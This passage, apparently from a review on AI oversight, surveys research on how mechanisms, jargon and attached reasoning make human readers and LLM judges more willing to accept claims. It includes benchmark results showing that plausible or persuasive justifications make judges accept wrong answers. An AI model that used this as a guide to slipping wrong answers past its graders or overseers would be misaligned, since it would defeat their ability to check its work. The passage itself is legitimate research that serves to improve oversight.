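People usually mention a fact because it bears on what they are saying, so a reader can reasonably assume that a brain fact in an explanation is relevant. Leong and McKenzie tested whether readers rely on this assumption in *Intentional Use of Logically Irrelevant Neuroscience Information*. In their first experiment, 305 people judged how confident a speaker was in bad explanations. They thought the speaker was more confident when the explanations included either neuroscience or statistics.

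In the second experiment, every explanation contained neuroscience, and 216 people said whether they endorsed using or ignoring it. The two-thirds who endorsed using it rated good and bad explanations almost equally high, at 0.80 and 0.55. Those who endorsed ignoring it rated good explanations 0.78 and bad ones −0.74. Most readers therefore meant to count the neuroscience, rather than trying to disregard it and failing.

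Names have a similar effect. In *The explanatory effect of a label*, Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) described people who behave oddly and explained the behaviour by a tendency to behave that way. Readers found this circular explanation more satisfying when the tendency had a name. The researchers argue that a name leads people to infer that the behaviour has a common cause.

The assumption of relevance is more a part of the gap-filling account than a rival to it, because it explains why readers would think that words they don't know fill a gap. Cruz and Lombrozo think their results probably depend on readers assuming the jargon is legitimate and relevant. The real disagreement is about whether readers are making a mistake.

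Meyer and Keil argue that a circular explanation in physics terms can show readers where to look for the mechanism, and they tested this idea on 89 people. Participants who found such an explanation insightful also tended to say that it narrowed down the possible mechanisms (a correlation of 0.50) and that it would help them search for more information (0.42). These correlations may arise because people who like an explanation rate it highly on every question. Participants who said they already knew everything in the explanation found it about as insightful as others did, which is what one would expect if the insight came from the hint about where to look rather than from the content. But they supplied only 32 of the 178 ratings, and they reported what they had known after reading the explanation, when it is easy to think one already knew it.

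Both sides can be partly right. A real term may give readers a useful hint, which could partly explain why real jargon had a larger effect than invented jargon. But invented jargon still had an effect, even though it gives no true hint.

In the first three experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether the explanation was true. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that people may treat jargon as a placeholder for knowledge that someone else has. That is sensible for a reader who can ask an expert, but it doesn't much help an overseer who has to decide alone.

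### Empty reasons at the photocopier

A more radical idea is that people respond to the form of a reason and ignore its content. The usual evidence is a field experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a New York university and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and others heard a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

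| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 agreed | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 agreed | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Ellen Langer and her co-authors inferred that people follow a script for small favours, agreeing if they are given any reason, and start to think when the favour would inconvenience them.

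Popular accounts often leave out the results for large favours and conclude that "because" is a magic word. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) re-examined the study's numbers. With small and large favours combined, 50% of the people who heard the empty reason agreed, against 37.5% of those who heard none, a difference of 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 11. The famous result is for small favours, where 14 out of 15 people agreed after hearing the empty reason and 9 out of 15 agreed after hearing none, a difference of just over two standard errors. The evidence that the empty reason works better for small favours than for large ones is weaker still, with an estimated difference of 33 percentage points and a standard error of 19.

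Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran further experiments at copying machines. Two of them included the original requests for comparison, and neither reproduced the result. The content of the reason also mattered, as fewer people agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the reason was feeling really sick. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is a much weaker claim than the popular lesson. Folkes did not repeat the original experiment exactly, so the effect may exist under some conditions, but the original data are too noisy to show that it does.

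The jargon experiments are also evidence that an explanation needs more than the right form to satisfy readers. A circular explanation in plain words has the form of an explanation, but readers rated it 2.81 out of 7, while other readers rated complete explanations 4.40. So people do consider an explanation's content, at least when asked to rate it.

Empty explanations from an AI system have had mixed effects. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to start drawing a US Social Security pension. A third read a useful explanation from an AI agent after each practice answer, for example that someone with a long life ahead should file later to get higher monthly payments. Another third read an empty one, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The rest read none. In a later test without explanations,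 people who had read useful explanations were off by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 for those who had read empty ones and 2.9 for those who had read none.

People were about equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were useful or empty. But two of the three survey statements behind this score were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration, so the score may say little about the explanations. And people who had read empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who had read none, which is not what the photocopier story would lead one to expect. (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, did find that text without useful content raised the confidence of language models acting as judges.)

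### Two remedies

If jargon satisfies readers because they think it fills a gap, making them notice the gap should reduce their satisfaction. Cruz and Lombrozo tried two ways of making readers notice the gap.

In one experiment, 1,026 people rated explanations and then spent at least 30 seconds on a follow-up question, such as how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. Only the complete explanation answered that question. In the other experiment, 512 people rated circular explanations and then wrote their own explanations of the same phenomena. Both groups then rated the original explanations again. The published models' coefficients imply the following average satisfaction with circular explanations.

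| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question: plain words | 2.86 | 3.05 |
| Follow-up question: with jargon | 3.82 | 3.59 |
| Own explanation: plain words | 2.83 | 2.96 |
| Own explanation: with jargon | 3.91 | 3.50 |

The follow-up question cut jargon's advantage from 0.96 of a point to 0.54, and writing an explanation cut it from 1.08 to 0.54, so about half of the advantage remained in each case. With the follow-up question, nearly half of the narrowing came from higher ratings for the plain explanations, which is odd for a correction. The question may have raised those ratings by supplying missing information. For example, it mentions the dangerous chemicals that a circular explanation of the candles leaves out.

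As the account predicts, after writing their own explanations, people saw more gaps in the originals that had jargon (by 0.54 points) and hardly any more in the plain ones. But nobody rated the explanations twice without doing a task in between, so some of the change could come from rating them again. The closest comparison to a control is the group that read complete explanations before the follow-up question. Their preference for jargon, which was small to begin with, shrank by 0.16, compared with 0.41 for the circular explanations. Based on the confidence intervals, that difference could be due to chance.

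Writing an explanation had a stronger effect on how well people thought they could explain the phenomenon themselves. Before writing, they expected others to rate their explanation 0.83 points higher after reading jargon than after reading plain words. After writing, the difference fell to 0.23. Most found that they couldn't use the jargon. Among the 374 people whose explanations were good enough to analyse, only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any.

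Cruz and Lombrozo predicted that jargon would make people overrate their own explanations, but it didn't. When 421 new participants judged the explanations, they rated them higher than the writers had expected, whether or not the writers had read jargon. Jargon may instead have made people worse at telling which of their explanations were better. The correlation between writers' forecasts and the ratings they later received was lower for those who had read jargon but didn't reproduce it than for those who had read plain words, both before writing (0.06 versus 0.15) and after (0.16 versus 0.30). Writing the explanation improved the forecasts in both groups. These analyses were exploratory and all the correlations are low, so they are weak evidence that jargon in particular makes people worse at judging their own explanations.

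### Where the effect should be largest

On the gap-filling account, jargon should help most when readers notice a gap in a poor explanation but can't fill it themselves or check whether the jargon does. This fits the finding that scientists resisted reductive detail only in their own field, where they can tell that a term adds nothing to the explanation.

The effect of the explanation's quality is harder to reconcile with earlier work. In most of the neuroscience experiments, brain facts raised ratings of good and circular explanations about equally. The good explanations also had gaps, since each gave a reason without saying how it worked, and the brain facts may have seemed to fill them. But the minimal explanations in the jargon experiments had the same kind of gap, and jargon didn't raise their ratings. Difficulty may explain the difference. A plain mention of the brain raises ratings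 as much as a technical one and probably takes little effort to read. Jargon made the minimal explanations much harder to follow, which could have cancelled out any benefit from seeming to fill a gap. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying the size of the gap and the difficulty of the words separately.

The gap-filling account also has a limit that matters for oversight. It can't explain why people would find a claim more believable when it comes with a false mechanism that spells out every step, because such a mechanism leaves no obvious gap for jargon to fill. The mechanism that leads from raising twins to spotting tsunamis is an example.

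## Whether a mechanism changes belief in the claim itself

Vasil and Lombrozo tested the twins mechanism, along with mechanisms for other unlikely pairs, in five experiments with 1,730 people. Readers found a causal claim more believable when it came with a mechanism, but the mechanism raised their opinion of the explanation more than their belief in the claim.

Participants read about a survey of 160 people in a coastal town recently hit by a weak tsunami. Some read that the survey's designers had no particular hypothesis about twins and tsunamis. Others read that the designers expected a link because telling twins apart trains people to notice small changes. In four of the five experiments, participants also saw a table showing how many residents with and without twins had detected the tsunami early. They then rated the explanation or the causal relationship from 1 to 9. The table below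 gives the effect of a full mechanism in the four experiments that used one.

| Experiment | Distinctive feature | Rise in causal rating | Rise in explanation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Began with practice in reading data tables | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 2 | Drew less attention to the data | 0.44 | 1.04 |
| 3 | Showed no data and put the mechanism inside the claim | 1.37 | 2.07 |
| 4 | Used one agreement scale for both judgements | 0.37 | 0.70 |

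The difference between the two ratings is statistically significant in every experiment except 1a. Belief in the causal claim rose roughly two-fifths to two-thirds as much as the rating of the explanation. The neuroscience experiments showed the same pattern, but their effect on agreement was close to zero. This makes sense because, unlike the twins mechanism, an irrelevant fact about the brain doesn't explain how the cause would produce the effect.

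Experiment 3 most resembles the position of an overseer who reads an answer and its reasons but has no data, and it produced the largest effect on belief. The lack of data may not be the only reason for the larger effect, because this experiment also put the mechanism in the statement that participants rated. It also had only 91 participants. The mechanism pointer, which leaves the pathway vague, raised the causal rating by 0.48 in this experiment, about a third as much as the full mechanism. In the two other experiments that included a pointer, it had no significant effect on causal ratings. So the content of the mechanism matters, even when it is made up.

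In experiment 4, Vasil and Lombrozo told all participants that two of the three researchers expected a positive correlation. The mechanism still raised causal ratings by 0.37, so the whole effect can't come from participants believing in a link just because the survey's designers expected one.

In the same experiment, reading a mechanism also changed beliefs about cases it never mentioned. For example, participants rated whether an expert in spotting forged artworks or a motivational speaker was more likely to detect a tsunami early. Reading the mechanism moved answers to such questions by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale towards the person it implied, here the art expert. Strong data on the original pair made no difference to these answers. A reader who accepts a false mechanism may therefore also form false beliefs that the writer never stated.

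### How a mechanism changes the use of evidence

Data affected belief far more than mechanisms did. In experiment 2, going from no association to a perfect one raised the causal rating from 2.59 to 7.46, an increase about eleven times the effect of the mechanism. This is reassuring for an overseer who has good data and looks at it, but mechanisms can also influence which data people look at and how they interpret it.

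*Causal Mechanisms* (Johnson and Ahn, 2017) describes a 1995 experiment in which one group judged how strongly sentences such as "John does not know how to drive" implied a correlation with traffic accidents. A second group decided what had caused John's accident after reading either the original sentence or a purely statistical one of matched strength, that John is much more likely than other people to have an accident. People were much more willing to attribute the accident to the stated factor when it supplied a mechanism. Johnson and Ahn conclude that a mechanism does more than suggest a correlation. The comparison is a bit unfair to the statistical sentence, though, because being accident-prone is hardly a cause of accidents and itself needs a cause.

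Johnson and Ahn also cite work by Jonathan Fugelsang and Valerie Thompson, who showed people data on how often a possible cause and an effect occurred together. The data had more influence when people could see how the cause might work, as with severed brake lines and a car accident, than when they couldn't, as with a flat tyre and a car that won't start. It is less clear that an unfamiliar mechanism supplied by the experimenter also makes data more influential. Vasil and Lombrozo found such a pattern in causal ratings in experiment 1a, but not in any of their later experiments.

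People are also less likely to check what happens without a cause when that cause is plausible. In *Differences in the Weighting and Choice of Evidence*, Goedert, Ellefson and Rehder let participants choose which cases to inspect before judging a cause. Participants investigating a plausible cause, such as severed brake lines, asked less often about cases where the cause was absent than those investigating an implausible one, such as leather seats. Those cases can expose a false claim. If cars without leather seats crash just as often as cars with them, the seats are not to blame, but someone who looked only at crashed cars with leather seats could not discover this.

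People's existing beliefs about causes also seem to depend little on how often the effect happens without the cause. Fugelsang, Thompson and Dunbar (2006), in *Examining the representation of causal knowledge*, asked 60 students about 40 pairs of causes and effects, including smoking and lung cancer. For each pair, the students rated how believable it was that the cause could produce the effect. They also estimated how many of ten people with the cause would show the effect, and how many of ten without it. Across the pairs, believability correlated strongly with the first estimate (0.83) but not reliably with the second (−0.20). The second estimate did help predict believability once the first was taken into account, so the students didn't ignore it completely. Still, a mechanism makes it easy to imagine the effect following the cause, but doesn't show how often the effect would happen without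 the cause.

When people see the effect without the cause, they can explain it away. In the experiments of *Illusory or normative?*, participants judged whether a medicine cured a disease and then explained why some patients had recovered without it. They suggested hidden causes such as stronger immunity or a milder case. These are sensible guesses, but they can protect a false belief in the medicine if people don't apply them equally to the patients who took it and recovered.

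Prior beliefs can reasonably affect how people read data. Suppose eight out of ten patients recover whether or not they take a pill. People who see such data often conclude that the pill works, because so many patients who took it got better. Psychologists call this the outcome-density bias. On a Bayesian account, these people already thought the pill might well work, and the limited data did not fully override that belief. The preprint *Manipulating Prior Causal Beliefs Through Causal Mechanism Information Affects the Outcome-Density Bias* tested this account on 300 people by using statistics and information about the mechanism to change their prior beliefs. The bias changed as predicted, and it disappeared in one condition that brought the prior belief close to zero. Because the experimenters combined the two kinds of information, the result can't show how much effect the mechanism information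 had by itself. But it suggests that such information can prevent false causal beliefs as well as encourage them.

### When naming a step lowers belief

There is also evidence that a mechanism can weaken belief. *Interpolating causal mechanisms* (Stephan, Tentori and colleagues, 2021) reports seven experiments in which people received identical data about a cause and its effect. Some participants then learned that the cause acts directly, and others that it acts through an intermediate step. Those who knew about the step judged the link between cause and effect less probable. Stephan and colleagues call this the "paradox of knowing more".

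An invented example shows why this is a mistake. Suppose that 80 out of 100 patients recover after taking a drug, and researchers later discover that the drug works by reducing inflammation. The recovery rate is still 80%, because the 20 patients who did not recover already include anyone whose inflammation the drug failed to reduce. Stephan and colleagues think people confuse discovering an existing step with adding a new one, which would give the process another point at which it could fail.

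This result seems to contradict the rise in causal ratings that Vasil and Lombrozo found, but the two sets of experiments put people in different situations. People in the seven experiments were told that the cause produces the effect, so they only had to judge how strong the link was. Those who read about twins and tsunamis had good reason to doubt that there was a link. A mechanism could make people more confident that a cause works while making them expect it to work less often. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the scale that Vasil and Lombrozo mostly used, from "no causal relationship" to "very strong causal relationship", mixes the two judgements. An overseer usually has to decide whether a claim is true, so the twins experiments are probably the better guide.

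Extra steps in a causal account may not put readers off. *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*, an experimental study of people faced with conflicting causal accounts of the same data, found that a preference for more complex accounts was more common than a preference for simpler ones. Some participants adopted whichever account had the most attractive promised outcome.

### When a mechanism should change belief

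A claim together with a mechanism can be much less probable than the claim alone. Suppose a mechanism has five steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

So each step sounds safe, but the mechanism as a whole is wrong about two times in five. With ten such steps, the chance that the whole mechanism is right falls to 0.35. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, note that people often overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. In their first experiment, more experience with the individual events did not reduce the overestimation.

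The 0.59 is the probability of the whole mechanism. The claim may be more likely, because it could be true for some other reason. A mechanism can therefore provide real support, by splitting a question the reader can't answer into smaller ones they can. A reader who thought a claim was unlikely, then finds good independent grounds to be 90% sure of each of the five steps, should now think it is at least 59% likely.

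That confidence is justified only if every step deserves it. Parents of twins surely do get better at telling their own children apart, but it is much less likely that this skill carries over to the sea. If that second step has a 2% chance of being right, the whole mechanism has at most a 2% chance. The text presents both steps in the same tone, and a reader who judges the story by its average step will miss the weak one.

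An overseer who can't assess the steps can only consider that the author was able to supply a mechanism at all. How strongly this supports the claim depends on how often the author can supply one for true claims compared with false ones. The next table applies Bayes' rule to two imaginary authors, using invented figures. The reader initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true.

| How often the author finds a plausible mechanism | Belief if the author offers one | Belief if the author finds none |
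|---|---|---|
| 80% of true claims, 20% of false claims | 80% | 20% |
| 95% of true claims, 90% of false claims | 51% | 33% |

For the first author, the ratio is 0.80 to 0.20, so a mechanism turns even odds into odds of four to one. For the second, more fluent author, the ratio is 0.95 to 0.90, so the reader learns almost nothing from a mechanism. The last column shows that the fluent author's rare failures to produce one are much more informative than the successes. If someone who can explain nearly anything can't explain this claim, the reader has a reason to doubt it.

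The result also depends on how likely the reader thought the claim was before seeing the mechanism. If the reader starts at 5%, which is too high for the claim about twins and tsunamis, a mechanism from the first author raises this to about 17%, and one from the second raises it to 5.3%. An explanation alone therefore doesn't make a far-fetched claim probable, even when its author has a good record.

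These rates depend on the reader as well as the author, because the reader judges whether a mechanism is plausible. A seismologist would reject many tsunami mechanisms that convince other people. The same author would therefore succeed less often with false claims, and a mechanism the seismologist accepted would be stronger evidence for the claim. A reader with no relevant knowledge learns the least from a mechanism and has the most reason to ignore it.

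By this standard, it is hard to say whether the participants in the twins experiments made a mistake. Vasil and Lombrozo wrote a mechanism for every pair, so their ability to produce one was not evidence that a claim was true. But the participants were told that the mechanism came from researchers who were designing a survey, and researchers who have a specific idea and test it might well be right more often than chance. A rise of half a point on a nine-point scale could be a reasonable response to that. It would be much less reasonable if the participants knew that the researchers could write an equally good mechanism for the opposite claim.

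### A mechanism that misled doctors

Doctors once prescribed heart drugs on the basis of a plausible mechanism, until a trial showed that the drugs were killing patients. After a heart attack, some people have extra heartbeats, called premature ventricular beats, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed that they would also prevent sudden deaths. Doctors often prescribed them, as Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*.

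The evidence for the last step was missing. According to Wiki Journal Club, studies in the 1970s and 1980s were too small to settle whether suppressing the beats helped patients. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was large enough. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) states that whether the drugs reduce the risk of sudden death "is not known". Many doctors had in effect set a low threshold for acting on a claim that the specialists who tested it still regarded as open.

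The trial randomly assigned patients to a placebo or one of two drugs, encainide and flecainide. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final results, after an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs died 2.4 times as often as patients on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. About two-thirds of all the deaths came from heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* puts the risk of such a death at 3.6 times the risk on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9).

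The drugs did suppress the extra beats, so anyone who checked that step of the mechanism would have found it sound. The link between extra beats and sudden death was also real. But the inference that removing the beats in this way would remove the danger was wrong, and the death counts alone don't show exactly why. The beats may have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart and not a cause of death, or suppressing them may have helped a little while the drugs did greater harm by another route. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: first CAST ... then CAST-II* reports that in a second trial, patients on a third drug, moricizine, also had an excess of cardiac deaths in their first two weeks of treatment, and the investigators stopped the trial early.

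*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), a paper in *The American Journal of Cardiology*, points out that the earlier pharmaceutical records on the two drugs covered more than 3,000 patients and gave no sign of the danger. This is probably because such records lack a comparable group of untreated patients. When someone who has had a heart attack dies suddenly, the disease seems to be the cause, and only a comparison with similar patients on placebo can show that there are too many such deaths. People tend to neglect this comparison when they already have a plausible cause in mind.

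This mechanism was an honest explanation, and doctors had evidence for several of its steps. That makes the case more worrying than one in which jargon fooled them. The case doesn't show how often plausible mechanisms mislead experts, since the trial is famous because its result was so surprising. The trial also didn't show that the drugs are dangerous for everyone with heart disease. The flecainide review argues that doctors later applied the result too widely, to people with conditions such as cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, without direct data.

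## Language models that grade answers with explanations attached

Cai and colleagues tested how much a plausible explanation changes an LLM judge's verdict on the same answer. On average, 14 judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only 29.7% of the same answers with a plain justification. Most of that drop came from small models.

### Fixed answers with different explanations

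The benchmark, JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), consists of questions about images from existing datasets of medical images, charts, and pictures that can lead models to describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 180 of the questions, 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Each judge then saw the image, the question and the answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The two "correct" verdicts counted as acceptance.

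Each answer came in versions with no explanation, with GPT-5.4 mini's own reasoning trace, with a plain justification, and with persuasive rewrites of the trace. The rewrites used 41 techniques, ranging from flattery to threats.

Two kinds of control text gave no support to the answer: the vacuous paragraph described earlier and a mismatched explanation, which was a reasoning trace taken from another question in the same domain. For example, one question asked which country on a chart ended with the second-lowest GDP per capita. The plain justification identified the two lowest lines on the chart and named the upper one, while a mismatched explanation might discuss the burden of disease in Tajikistan.

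| Text beside the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Vacuous paragraph | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 |
| Mismatched explanation | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 |

Even without explanations, the judges did poorly. They accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and their average rates imply a d′ of only about 0.5. All three kinds of plausible explanation made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Plain justifications changed d′ by just 0.04 on average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.26, so the judges could have lost nearly a third of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, or increased it by almost half.

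The judges' accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, from 58.3%, because they also accepted more right answers. But the justifications would do more to mislead a developer who used these judges to estimate how many questions GPT-5.4 mini got right. Although it got 47% right, counting the accepted answers would suggest 67% when the judges saw only answers, and 78% when they also saw plain justifications.

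Explanations also overturned confident verdicts. Judges that had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" accepted it 36–39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, for example because the order of the options varied, but judges accepted these answers only 10% of the time when they came with the vacuous paragraph.

Persuasive rhetoric made no difference on average. Cai and colleagues had three language models rate how rhetorical each text was, and across the 41 techniques these ratings did not correlate with the drop in how many wrong answers the judges rejected. An ordinary argument for the answer was enough to cause that drop. GPT-5.4 mini could make such an argument for every answer it gave, right or wrong, so its arguments gave the judges almost no reason to change their verdicts, as with the fluent author in the earlier example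 of Bayes' rule.

### Empty and mismatched explanations

The vacuous paragraph made the judges slightly stricter, though it should have made them more lenient if they accepted anything in the form of an explanation. The mismatched explanations made all 14 judges stricter, most of them by a lot. The average judge rejected more than half of the right answers that came with a mismatched explanation.

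Rejecting those answers is understandable, because when a model's reasoning is about a different chart, something has probably gone wrong and the answer may be wrong too. But in this experiment the mismatch was unrelated to whether the answer was right, and d′ hardly changed.

The judges therefore seem to detect whether a text supports the particular answer, but they are much worse at detecting whether it is true of the image. This was especially clear when Cai and colleagues tested 11 of the judges with every image replaced by a blank one, which showed nothing that the explanations described. Plain justifications still cut the rejection rate from 59.9% to 37.1% for wrong answers and from 54.3% to 29.6% for right answers.

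The closest human comparison is the pension experiment, where empty explanations made people no more satisfied than no explanation did. The judges behaved in roughly the same way, although they gave verdicts whereas the people rated their satisfaction. The jargon experiments showed that people can find an empty explanation more satisfying when it contains jargon, but they compared one empty explanation with another, while the judges' verdicts compare an empty explanation with none. Judges may still respond to some empty text, given the rise in confidence that Lukassen and colleagues found.

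The vacuous paragraph is also an imperfect control. It refers to "highlighted regions" and "annotations", which many of the images probably lack, and expresses only "moderate confidence" in its conclusion. Four human raters gave it 3.2 out of 5 for readability, compared with about 4.75 for the reasoning traces and persuasive rewrites. The judges may have become slightly stricter because the paragraph was clumsy or made false statements about the image, so a well-written empty text might have had a different effect.

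### Large differences between judges

Eight of the 14 judges were open models, whose weights anyone can download, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The other six were proprietary models from Google and OpenAI. The two groups' averages, calculated from the published results for each judge, are very different.

| | Wrong answers rejected: no explanation | Wrong answers rejected: plain justification | Average change in c |
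|---|---|---|---|
| Six proprietary judges | 37.4% | 35.9% | −0.07 |
| Eight open judges | 46.1% | 25.0% | −0.63 |

The 12.7-point drop is an average of a very large effect on small open models and a small effect on proprietary ones, so it would have been much smaller if Cai and colleagues had tested more proprietary models. With reasoning traces instead of justifications, the drops were 4.6 points for the proprietary judges and 20.7 for the open ones.

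The average for the proprietary models also combines opposite effects. Four of the six rejected fewer wrong answers when they saw a plain justification, by 4 to 8 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more.

Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter when any text accompanied the answer. Its criterion rose by 0.11 or 0.12 with plain justifications, reasoning traces, persuasive rewrites and the vacuous paragraph alike, so whether the text supported the answer made no visible difference. It also reacted less than any other judge to mismatched explanations. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With plain justifications, it rejected 38.5% of wrong answers, up from 28.1%, and 16.7% of right ones, down from 22.6%, which raised its d′ by 0.50.

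That gain is uncertain. With only 180 answers, the standard error of such a change is about 0.3 if the two sets of verdicts are independent. The true error is probably somewhat smaller because the same answers were graded both times, but Luna is also the most extreme of 14 judges, so chance is more likely to have inflated its gain. Luna's d′ also rose by 0.29 with the vacuous paragraph, which contains no information about the image. Something other than the content of the explanations, possibly just chance, must therefore account for part of the gain.

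A judge's own ability to answer the questions also doesn't explain which judges resisted the justifications. Luna could answer only 47% of the questions itself. Gemini 3 Flash could answer 74%, the most of any judge, yet its rejection rate for wrong answers was 7.6 points lower when it saw justifications.

Reasoning may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cai and colleagues set every proprietary judge to its lowest available reasoning level, which was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and "none" for the GPT models. But reasoning did little for small models. When six of the open judges had to think step by step before giving a verdict, explanations still raised their average rating of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 without reasoning. With reasoning, they also rated wrong answers higher even when no explanation was attached.

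### Easy questions and instructions to be careful

A judge that can answer a question correctly should be harder to mislead about it. To test this, Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions. The judges answered 93% of these questions correctly themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers without explanations and about 77% with persuasive explanations, a drop roughly half as large as on the main set.

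GPT-5.4 mini lost 7 points as a judge even though it could answer 98.5% of the questions. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna lost no points. Since this set contains no right answers, the result can't show whether the other judges became more lenient or less able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The experimenters also added a sentence of advice to the instructions of ten judges. Persuasive explanations had cut these judges' rejection rate for wrong answers from 40.2% to 24.4%.

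| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Even the best instruction recovered well under half of the loss, and two judges account for most of its benefit. When told to be conservative, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B, two of Google's open models, each rejected about 22 percentage points more of the wrong answers, but also about 15 points more of the right ones. The other eight judges gained only 2 points on average, and two of them rejected slightly fewer wrong answers. With either of the two best instructions, d′ calculated from the average rates stays at about 0.5, so the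 instructions made some judges stricter without making them better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

Working out the answer first should help more than that, since it gives the judge something to compare with the answer it is grading. But the instructions also told judges to output only the letter of their verdict, so a judge without a separate reasoning stage had nowhere to work out an answer. This makes it a weak test of whether working out the answer first helps.

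### Reasoning chains shown to weak and strong judges

In text-only tasks, judges often see the long reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten models judge answers to factual and mathematical questions, both with and without seeing that reasoning. They classed GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong judges, and seven smaller open models as weak ones.

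In one test, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered 500 factual questions that people had typed into Google and got 23% right. The next table restates the results for four judges as shares of the wrong and right answers, which makes it possible to calculate d′.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only → with reasoning | Right answers accepted: answer only → with reasoning | d′ |
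|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning misleads weak judges, while strong judges can partly use it as evidence. The first conclusion is well supported. Qwen3-8B accepted nearly every answer when shown the reasoning, and the other weak judges also accepted more.

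The second conclusion is more doubtful. Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts were right 84% of the time with reasoning and 76% without it, but more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so any judge that rejected more answers, both right and wrong, would have scored better. If half the answers had been right, the same acceptance rates would have lowered its accuracy from 81% to 74%. The d′ of all three strong judges fell slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance. On these questions, the reasoning seems to have made strong judges stricter and weak ones more lenient, with no sign that it made any of the four better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

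(The verdicts themselves encourage strictness. The instructions told judges to say "certain" if they were sure that the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a judge that merely had doubts counted as rejecting the answer.)

The opposite distortion appears on easy arithmetic problems, where 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. When the model judged those answers, seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75% to 95%, because it accepted 99% of them. The share of wrong answers it accepted also rose, from 40% to 87%, though there were only 30 wrong answers.

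Reasoning also misled strong judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning for the factual questions, the share of wrong answers that GPT-4o accepted rose from 17% to 87%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose from 12% to 63%, while its acceptance of right answers fell from 92% to 78%. These rates imply that d′ fell from about 2.5 to 0.7 for GPT-4o and from 2.6 to 0.4 for Claude. Both judges therefore became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a stricter cut-off could not fix, whereas Cai and colleagues found a change in leniency.

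Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when its answer is wrong. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o, when it saw no reasoning, accepted only 64% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to the arithmetic problems, although 96% were right. It had accepted 93% of Qwen3-8B's. A difference in how the two models presented their answers might explain this gap, and could also have inflated the apparent effect of the reasoning. The result is important enough to repeat with other strong models writing the answers.

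### Irrelevant and false sentences in the reasoning

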